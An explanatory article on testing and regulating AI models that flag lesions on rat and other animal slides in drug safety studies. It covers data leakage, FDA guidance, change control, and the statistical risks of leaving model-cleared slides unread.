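Suppose a collection has ten studies of 100 slides each. In five studies, 90% of the slides are abnormal, and in the other five, 10% are. A model that had learned only to recognise each study's stain could label every slide from the first five studies abnormal and every other slide normal. It would be right 90% of the time on a test set drawn at random from the collection, but its labels for a new study would be no better than guesses.

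How much leaks depends on what the developer keeps apart:

| Unit kept apart | What training and test sets can still share |
|---|---|
| Tiles | Tissue from the same slide |
| Slides | Other slides from the same animal |
| Animals | Animals on the same drug, with the same batch of stain |
| Studies | Other studies of the same drug |
| Drugs | The laboratory, its stain and its scanner |
| Laboratories | Species, strain and types of lesion |

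A drug company's own compound is always new to the model, so the model needs to be tested at least on compounds that were left out of its training, as Slootweg and colleagues did for rat kidneys. If the laboratory is also new to the model, the test should include slides from laboratories that supplied none for training.

Leakage can also happen before the main training begins. TRACE's developers, for example, pretrained its encoder on kidney tissue from the test studies. Moutselos and Maglogiannis treat the results on their own slides as development evidence because an earlier team had pretrained the underlying model on images from the same public collection. Trying twenty versions of a model on the test slides and keeping the best one is a milder form of the problem, because part of that version's advantage over the others will be luck.

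The FDA asks for this kind of separation in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It asks companies to explain how they kept the test data independent, justify any overlap, identify the data behind any pretrained model and give confidence intervals for all accuracy figures. Where a person works with the model's output, it also asks companies to evaluate the person and the model together. For flags, that means testing pathologists as they read with the flags visible. None of the developers' accuracy figures for animal slides come from such a test.

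The number of studies in the test matters more than the number of slides. If a model detects the drug's main lesion in all 20 of its test studies, its true failure rate across studies could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Adding more slides from the same 20 studies would hardly lower that limit, whereas testing 60 studies with no failures would lower it to about 5%.

### The rules in late 2026

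No regulator appears to have issued rules specifically for AI flags in animal safety studies. The closest guidance is the FDA's final 2023 document on slide scans and its 2025 document on AI, which was still a draft in mid-2026. Both are recommendations, but the GLP regulations behind them are binding.

The 2023 guidance covers reading and peer review on whole-slide images in GLP studies, but does not mention AI. The FDA does not consider a scan an exact copy of the glass slide. If pathologists diagnose from scans, the laboratory should validate the scanning system for that use, follow written procedures, protect the files from loss or alteration, and archive them. It must also keep the glass slides. The signed pathology report should state whether the pathologist read glass or scans.

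The 2025 draft covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including information from animal studies. It has seven steps, which a company could apply to a liver model as follows:

1. State the question, such as which rat liver slides contain a lesion.
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model does and what other evidence people will use.
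3. Assess the risk that a wrong output leads to a harmful decision.
4. Write a plan for testing the model, with stricter tests for higher risks.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

The context of use has to be narrow, because a claim such as "the model helps pathologists find lesions" would be too vague to test. A better version would state that the model flags suspected necrosis on rat liver slides from studies of up to 13 weeks, and that the pathologist sees the flags only after reading the whole slide and recording a diagnosis. Evidence for this use would not cover dogs, two-year studies or flags shown during the first read.

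The FDA judges a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one of its examples, an AI system checks the fill level of drug vials, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. An error could do serious harm, but the model has little influence, so the risk is medium. In the other, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose that might cause a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. By the same reasoning, showing a model's flags after the pathologist has carefully read the slide unaided would be medium risk. Showing them during the first read would be riskier because they influence where the pathologist looks.

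The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, or uses that only improve efficiency and don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Some exploratory studies may therefore fall outside it. A company that called flags an efficiency tool would find it hard to argue that they don't affect reliability, since most of the time saved comes from looking less at unflagged tissue.

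The FDA's plans are uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a page from the agency's drug centre, still called the 2025 document a draft in mid-2026. It also lists ten principles for good AI practice that FDA officials wrote with the European Medicines Agency and published in January 2026. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that another document planned for 2026 will cover software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, but does not mention animal studies. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have raised doubts about the pace of the agency's AI work, though the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority. The documents may also be harder to find because US agencies now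 write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

The OECD sets the GLP principles that many countries follow. In a 2021 talk, *The use of Digital Pathology for GLP compliant Primary Pathology Evaluation*, Matt Jacobsen of AstraZeneca said that the OECD's 2020 update to its GLP questions and answers did not rule out digital slides. The OECD's document 17 covers computerised systems in GLP laboratories, and a laboratory would have to apply it to a model as it would to other software. The OECD does not appear to have published GLP guidance specifically on AI.

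The toxicologic pathology societies have also concentrated on scans. A committee of the US society surveyed the use of digital slides in 2019, and Forest, Aeffner and colleagues reported the results in *Scientific and Regulatory Policy Committee Brief Communication*. An expert workshop held by the European society covered the steps needed for regulators to accept digital pathology. Neither society appears to have taken an official position on AI flags in GLP studies, so a company has no agreed minimum sensitivity or number of test studies to aim for.

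### When the model's measurement is a study result

Zuraw distinguishes a model that supports the pathologist's reading from one whose measurements go into the study's results. If a model flags a group of dividing liver cells, the pathologist decides whether to record a finding. If a model instead counts the dividing cells in every liver, the report can list the counts and a statistician can compare them across dose groups.

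In the second case, the model is a measuring instrument, like a blood analyser, and the laboratory has to keep its output as study data and show that its measurements are accurate. Showing accuracy is difficult with a neural network because nobody can trace step by step how it reaches a result. Charles River's *AI-Assisted Digital Pathology Image Analysis Services for Discovery and Safety Assessment* describes its solution as "black box" testing, which judges a program by its outputs for chosen inputs without explaining how it produced them. For instance, a laboratory could have pathologists count dividing cells in a set of images, then compare their counts with the model's.

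A wrong measurement enters a group's average unless somebody checks the marked cells. But a decision aid can be riskier, because its flags can influence where the pathologist looks across dozens of tissues, whereas a laboratory typically measures one feature in one organ that the pathologist already suspects. The two uses can also overlap. If the software displays "6% of tissue affected" and the pathologist chooses a severity grade to match, the model has largely determined the result, even though only the grade appears in the report.

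### Keeping a record of the flags

It is unclear whether a laboratory has to archive flags that serve only as a decision aid. The FDA's guidance on scans says that laboratories need not keep temporary adjustments a pathologist makes while viewing, such as changes in brightness or annotations. A laboratory could argue that a flag is an annotation, but the software adds it before the pathologist reaches a diagnosis, and it may change the diagnosis. The FDA does want laboratories to document and keep any image processing done before the pathologist receives the image, such as colour changes, and a coloured overlay is arguably more like that. Neither guidance document specifically calls for the pathology report to state whether the pathologist saw flags.

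The FDA has been more specific about disagreements between people. In a draft on peer review, quoted in RAPS's *Pathology Peer Review in Toxicology Studies*, it recommended that a reviewer who disagrees with the first pathologist's interpretation document the difference before the two discuss it. Rejecting a model's flag is also a kind of disagreement, but a model can raise hundreds of false alarms in a study, and explaining each one in writing would use up much of the time the model saves.

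Software could keep the record automatically, storing for each slide the model's version, threshold and score, the position of every flag, and whether the pathologist had the flags switched on. This takes far less storage than the scan. If a drug later damaged the kidneys of trial volunteers, the company could check whether the model had flagged anything on the rats' kidney slides and whether the pathologist had relied on it. Companies may be reluctant to create a record that inspectors could use to question every rejected flag, but without one, nobody could tell whether the pathologist had seen and dismissed a lesion or the model had never marked it.

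### Changing a model

A locked model doesn't change while people use it. Locking has to cover the tissue detection, colour processing and flagging threshold as well as the network, because a change to any of them can change the flags.

A laboratory should use the same version of the model for a whole study. Suppose ten of the 20 rats in every group, including the controls, have the same faint background lesion. The pathologist reads the control and high-dose slides with a version that flags six of the ten. The supplier then installs a more sensitive version, which flags nine of the ten in the low-dose group. A pathologist who recorded only the flagged lesions would report six in the controls and nine in the low-dose group, an apparent drug effect caused by the update. If the new version were less sensitive, the update could hide a real effect at the lower doses and make the NOAEL too high.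 If the laboratory has to change versions during a study, it should run the new one on every group, including the controls, and have the pathologist re-read the slides on which the flags differ.

Change control means describing a change to the model, deciding what to retest based on what the change could affect, and approving the new version only after those tests. In its 2025 draft, the FDA says that a company may have to repeat some of the seven steps, depending on how much a change affects performance. The FDA discusses this mainly for drug manufacturing, where a model may run for years, and notes that regulators usually assess AI on locked data from a single point in time. One safety study fits that description, but a laboratory that uses the same tool in many studies is closer to the manufacturing case and needs to keep checking the tool's accuracy.

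The model may also need retesting when nobody has altered it, because a new scanner or stain changes the images it receives. Laboratories have to keep the glass slides, so they can scan a set of old slides on the old and new scanners and compare the model's flags. To test a new stain, they need to cut fresh sections from stored tissue. For a new species or strain, they need new slides with expert diagnoses, because the old test slides contain no examples of it.

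A fixed test set can show whether an update has made the model worse, but it becomes less informative as developers adjust each version to do well on it. Recent studies that the developers have never seen are a better test of accuracy. The laboratory should also save the model's flags from each study, because a supplier of cloud software may retire the version that produced them long before an inspector asks about it.

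## Whether slides the model clears can be left unread

A laboratory would save the most reading time if pathologists never opened the slides that a model clears. Funk and colleagues suggest this for regulatory toxicity studies, with AI first excluding every organ without lesions and pathologists reading only the rest. Slootweg and colleagues write that a better version of their kidney model could "rule out normal slides", though they also describe the aim more cautiously, as giving those slides lower priority.

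The case for leaving cleared slides unread rests on five claims:

1. Most tissue in a safety study is normal.
2. The model rarely clears a slide that has a lesion.
3. The few lesions it clears would not change the study's conclusion.
4. Pathologists miss just as many lesions themselves.
5. Pathologists spend the time they save on harder slides.

Neither team states all five claims. The first is true. The second is false for Slootweg's model, and the third depends on whether the model misses a drug's lesions one at a time or all together. Nobody appears to have tested the fourth and fifth on animal slides.

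### Most tissue is normal

About 85% of Slootweg's test slides came from animals with no recorded kidney lesion, even though most compounds in the collection were known to damage the liver or kidney. Necrosis, a common liver lesion, appears on only 2.5% of the liver slides in the same collection, according to *Deep Learning-based Modeling for Preclinical Drug Safety Assessment*. A study of a well-tolerated drug would probably have even fewer lesions.

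Normal slides provide information. A report that a drug does not harm the kidney means little unless somebody has looked at kidneys from the high-dose group. The large share of normal slides also makes a weak model look good.

### How many lesions the model clears

Slootweg and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 89%. Their percentages imply roughly these counts for the 7,288 test slides:

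| | Abnormal slides | Normal slides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 694 | 2,591 | 3,285 |
| Cleared | 425 | 3,578 | 4,003 |
| Total | 1,119 | 6,169 | 7,288 |

Of the 4,003 slides the model clears, 3,578 are normal, a negative predictive value of 89%. If 4,003 slides were cleared at random, about 615 would be abnormal and the negative predictive value would be 85%. The model clears 425 abnormal slides, 31% fewer. Some of those 425 may have no visible lesion, because each label applies to an animal rather than a slide, but a laboratory that left all the cleared slides unread would still be taking a large risk.

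The same model would look better in a study with fewer lesions. If 5% of slides were abnormal, its negative predictive value would rise to 97%, but random clearing would reach 95%, and the model would still clear 38% of the abnormal slides. Anyone judging a model for this use should therefore check what share of abnormal slides it clears, and interpret its negative predictive value only alongside that of random clearing.

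Similar numbers appear in human medicine. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports a test on new patients, using thresholds the researchers had fixed on earlier cases. In the task of detecting cancer before surgery, the model excluded 76.9% of the negative cases from routine review, with a negative predictive value of 95.3%. About one in 21 of the excluded cases was therefore malignant, though the paper describes the exclusion as safe. The same model had a negative predictive value of 100% in a task on tissue removed at surgery, so a good result on one task is little evidence of how a model will perform on another.

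In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal classifications. That is encouraging, but most women in a screening programme have normal smears, so clearing smears at random would also have produced high agreement.

### How a few misses can hide a drug effect

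Supporters can reply that most missed lesions are harmless. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites Kronz and colleagues' study of prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients. Pathologists had missed 87 lesions, but finding them would definitely have changed the care of only 15 patients. Many misses in a rat study would also be harmless, because they would be background findings that occur equally in every group.

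The dangerous case is a faint lesion that the drug causes in a few animals. Suppose 3 of 10 high-dose rats have a minimal kidney lesion, and the model flags each affected slide with a probability of 54%, its sensitivity for the smallest lesions in Slootweg's test. If the misses are independent, the chance that it clears all three is:

0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.097, or about 10%

If the model always flags either all three or none, the chance that it misses all three is 46%. The average sensitivity is 54% in both cases, so a laboratory cannot work out from that figure alone how often it would miss the whole drug effect.

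A model that misses a drug's lesion in one rat will probably miss it in others. The drug usually damages the same cells in the same way in each rat, so if the model has never learned to distinguish that change from normal tissue, more examples will not help. The rats' slides also usually share a stain and a scanner, and a stain that hides the lesion on one slide will tend to hide it on the others. The clustering of Slootweg's slides by compound also suggests this, although the team warns against drawing firm conclusions from it. The paper reports sensitivity by lesion size but not by compound, so the strength of the effect is unknown.

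Perfect agreement between the slides is unlikely, but partial agreement is bad enough. If the model flags 90% of the lesions caused by half of all drugs and 18% of those caused by the other half, its average is still 54%.

| Affected rats | All missed, if misses are independent | All missed, if half of drugs are hard to detect | All missed, if misses always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
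| 3 | 10% | 28% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7% | 46% |

If the model's misses are independent from slide to slide, it would almost never clear all ten slides when all ten rats have a lesion. With the mixed group of drugs, however, it would clear all ten for about one drug in 14.

The model can also miss a lesion in only some of the affected rats. With three affected rats and independent misses, it clears one or two of the three slides about 75% of the time. The pathologist then records the lesion in one or two high-dose rats instead of three and may dismiss it as incidental.

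Leaving cleared slides unread also makes common background lesions harder to compare between groups. In the earlier heart example, 3 of 10 control rats and 8 of 10 high-dose rats had cardiomyopathy, with a p-value of about 0.07. If a model flagged 54% of the affected hearts in each group and nobody read the rest, the pathologist would record about two cases in the control group and four in the high-dose group. The p-value would rise to 0.63, making a likely drug effect look like chance.

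A laboratory could correct partial misses with a simple rule. If the pathologist confirms a lesion on any flagged slide, somebody reads that organ in every animal in the groups being compared. The model then has to flag only one affected slide, and a study of human tumours suggests that this is easier. In *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides*, Sinha, Yadav and colleagues (2026) ranked the slides of 35 ovarian cancer patients by how much tumour they appeared to contain. For every patient, the nine highest-ranked slides included at least one that a physician had marked as containing tumour, but they included the slide with the most tumour for only 85% of patients.

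Under this rule, pathologists would read the hearts and kidneys of older rats in full in nearly every study, because background lesions are common in those organs. The rule would save time mainly on organs that rarely have lesions, such as the pituitary in a short study. But if the model missed a drug-induced lesion in one of those organs in every rat, there would rarely be a background lesion to make a pathologist open the slides.

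### Whether pathologists miss as many

Pathologists do miss lesions. *Deep Learning-based Modeling for Preclinical Drug Safety Assessment* gives the example of focal liver necrosis, which can cover less than 1% of a section. The study's ten readers also often disagreed with the expert panel, though they were working quickly.

In human pathology, *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites a College of American Pathologists review of 116 studies. A second pathologist disagreed with the first report in a median of 18.3% of cases, and the disagreement was major in a median of 5.9%. These rates are hard to apply to missed lesions because the studies used 81 different definitions of a major disagreement, and a disagreement may mean that the first pathologist reported too much rather than too little.

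Even if a model missed only as many lesions as a pathologist, leaving its cleared slides unread would increase the total number missed, because the pathologist would still wrongly dismiss some lesions on the flagged slides. If a pathologist misses 5% of lesions unaided and 1% of those on flagged slides, the model can miss at most about 4% before the combination does worse than the pathologist alone. PathAI and Merck's liver model missed 22% of abnormal slides in independent testing.

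A peer reviewer may catch a lesion that the first pathologist overlooked, but can't catch one that the model missed if the reviewer also skips the slides the model cleared.

### Where the saved time would go

Pathologists already read normal slides quickly, so leaving them closed saves less than the number of slides suggests. At the 20 seconds per unflagged slide in the earlier timing example, a first pass of 2,400 slides gives:

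- 55% cleared: 1,320 slides × 20 seconds = 7.3 hours saved
- 80% cleared: 1,920 slides × 20 seconds = 10.7 hours saved

Skipping the cleared slides completely, instead of taking a quick look at each, would save about an extra day's work per study. Graf and colleagues recommend still checking the areas that the model classifies as healthy briefly and inspecting the rest in detail. A quick look would rarely reveal a few dead cells, but it could catch a large, unfamiliar lesion or a slide that the software had failed to analyse.

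It is also uncertain whether pathologists would spend the extra day on difficult slides. Participants at the industry meeting that Rajpoot and colleagues describe said that data handling and administration already took up much of their time. A company could easily respond to faster reading by setting an earlier deadline. A laboratory could check this by comparing the time its pathologists spend on each flagged slide before and after they stop reading the cleared ones.

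### Choosing a threshold for each organ

With a lower threshold, a model misses fewer lesions but also clears fewer normal slides. How many fewer depends on how well its scores separate normal from abnormal tissue. The table assumes the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Slootweg's kidney model had an AUC of 0.62, and TRACE averaged about 0.97 for five known liver lesions.

| Abnormal slides flagged | Normal slides cleared, AUC 0.62 | Normal slides cleared, AUC 0.97 |
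|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 97% |
| 95% | 11% | 84% |
| 99% | 3% | 63% |

At an AUC of 0.62, no threshold is both safe and useful. A laboratory that wanted to catch 95% of abnormal kidneys would also have to read 89% of the normal ones. At 0.97, the model could save a lot of reading even with a strict threshold, but TRACE got that score on lesions it had been trained on, and a new drug might cause a different lesion.

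Graf and colleagues faced the same trade-off in mouse livers. They allowed the model to miss, on average, up to 0.25% of abnormal pixels on their validation slides, then chose the setting within that limit that gave the fewest false alarms. When they tried to reduce misses further, the model raised too many false alarms on whole slides.

A single threshold for all organs would work badly because normal tissue varies more in some organs than in others. Suppose normal livers have an average anomaly score of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and normal kidneys have an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 5. A threshold of 25 would flag about 16% of normal kidneys. It would also clear a liver with a score of 18, which is four standard deviations above the liver average and almost certainly abnormal.

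The consequences of a missed lesion also vary by organ. Dying liver cells release enzymes that a blood test can detect, so a laboratory has some chance of noticing liver damage that the model missed. For an organ with no routine blood test, such as the retina, the laboratory should accept more false alarms to miss fewer lesions.

Developers can also set the threshold separately for each study. According to its abstract for the STP meeting, Merck's team did this for rat hearts, using the scores of each study's control animals. This helps with differences in stain, but the detector still had trouble with small lesions.

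Whatever the method, the laboratory needs a margin for error, because a threshold can miss more lesions with new compounds, as Slootweg's did.

### What safeguards can catch

The most reliable safeguard is for the pathologist to read every slide from the high-dose and control groups. Reading all the high-dose slides means that no lesion the drug causes at that dose is missed because its slide went unread. Reading all the control slides keeps the comparison fair. Suppose a background lesion occurs in five of ten rats in each group. If the pathologist reads all the high-dose slides but only the control slides the model flags, the counts could be five in the high-dose group and three in the controls, which would look like a drug effect.

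However, these two groups make up the whole first pass in a standard study, so the model could save time only during the read-down to lower doses, or in long studies where pathologists read every group. In those cases, the pathologist would at least know which lesion to look for and could test the model on it. If the pathologist found the lesion in 12 high-dose kidneys and the model had flagged all 12, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the model's sensitivity for that lesion was at least 78%. But lesions at lower doses are usually milder and harder to detect. If the model cleared slides with these lesions, the laboratory would still know that the drug harms the kidney but could set the NOAEL too high.

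A random audit of cleared slides can detect a model that is failing badly. If 1% of cleared slides were abnormal, the chance of finding no lesion in a random sample of n would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

A laboratory that reads a random sample of 299 cleared slides and finds no lesions can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared slides are abnormal. A much smaller audit would detect missed lesions in a model like Slootweg's. About 10.6% of the slides it cleared were abnormal, so a random sample of 30 would include at least one abnormal slide 97% of the time.

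A clean audit is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 1% is a share of cleared slides, not of abnormal slides. Suppose a study has 2,400 slides, 120 of them abnormal, and the model clears 2,000. One percent of 2,000 is 20 slides, so the model could miss nearly 17% of the abnormal slides and still pass the audit.

A random sample could also easily miss a drug effect in one organ. If the 2,000 cleared slides include three high-dose adrenal glands with a drug lesion, a random sample of 299 has only a 38% chance of including any of them. To raise the chance to 95%, the pathologist would have to read about 1,260 slides. Reading all 20 high-dose adrenal slides in the 80-rat study would include all three.

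Audits also take time. Sinha and colleagues cite 30 to 90 seconds for a pathologist to sort one human cancer slide. At that speed, 299 slides would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours, which could use up all 7.3 hours saved in the example with 55% of slides cleared. A laboratory could combine audits from several studies to monitor the model with less work, but the combined result might hide a failure in one study.

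Blood chemistry and organ weights provide a check independent of the slide image. If liver enzymes rise in the high-dose group, or the kidneys are heavier than the controls', the pathologist should read that organ in every animal, whatever the model's output. This could catch a lesion that the model missed in all ten rats in a group. The check is less useful for minimal lesions in a few animals. If an enzyme doubles in three of ten rats, the group average rises by only 30%, and a few dead cells may not raise the enzyme at all. Standard blood tests for kidney function can also stay normal until the damage is extensive.

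Rajpoot and colleagues suggest that AI agents could combine these measurements with the tissue findings, which would make such mismatches easier to spot. They give no figures for how many missed lesions this would reveal.

### A precedent in cervical screening

The best precedent for leaving cleared slides unread is AutoPap, a machine that US laboratories used to screen cervical smears in the 1990s. Regulators first approved it as a second check on smears that technicians had already called negative. The maker, NeoPath, then asked for permission to leave some smears unread. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that an FDA advisory panel rejected the request in 1996 and the company returned with data from about 31,500 slides. The FDA approved the new use in 1998. According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, a study of more than 25,000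 slides from five laboratories had found fewer missed abnormalities and fewer false alarms with AutoPap than with existing practice.

According to beudamed, a database of medical devices, the approval lets the machine clear at most 25% of the slides it successfully processes. The machine must also select at least 15% for a second manual review, and laboratories may not use it on slides they designate as "high risk". *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* records a further approval in 2001, for a second way of preparing the smears.

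AutoPap shows that regulators can accept unread slides when a company tests the whole procedure on a large scale. A toxicology laboratory could copy AutoPap's limits by treating all high-dose slides as high risk and capping the share that a model may clear. But AutoPap only had to recognise one family of cancers and their early stages in one kind of sample, while a model for safety studies has to deal with dozens of tissues and with damage that may be new. A woman whose smear AutoPap wrongly cleared might also be screened again a few years later, whereas a company may not repeat a rat study before it gives the drug to people.

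Some newer hospital research does not go as far as AutoPap did. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) estimates that its model could send 68.8% of biopsy cases to a faster route, but a pathologist would still sign out every case.

### Slides that nobody reads now

Supporters' strongest reply is that laboratories already leave many slides unread. In the 80-rat study, the pathologist examines most of the 2,400 lower-dose tissues only if the high-dose group shows an effect. A model could screen those slides without removing any step from the current procedure. At a specificity of 95%, it would raise about 120 false alarms, which would take the pathologist under three hours to check. But a cluster of flags in the middle-dose kidneys might reveal a lesion the pathologist had overlooked at the high dose.

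The same argument applies to early research. Companies run efficacy studies to find out whether a drug works in animals, and usually focus on the tissue they hope to treat. Graf and colleagues propose using their model to screen other organs from these animals, such as the liver, heart and spleen, for early signs of harm, but they have not tested this use. Doses in such studies are often low, so any lesions may be faint. But if no pathologist would otherwise examine these organs, the company is no worse informed when the model misses a lesion, and finding one could lead it to drop a harmful drug before paying for a full safety study.

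Even here, the model has to be accurate enough for its flags to be informative. If Slootweg's kidney model screened ten healthy control rats, it would flag about 4.2 of them on average. If it screened ten dosed rats, three of them with a minimal lesion, it would flag about 4.6. The company could not detect the drug effect by comparing these numbers, so a pathologist would have to read the flagged slides to find it.

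A clear result could also do harm if a company took it as evidence that a drug was safe for the kidney. The company might then choose higher doses for the next study or look less closely at the kidneys there. It can avoid this by using early flags only as a reason to investigate further, and by having a pathologist read the organ in full in the later GLP study whether or not the model flagged it.
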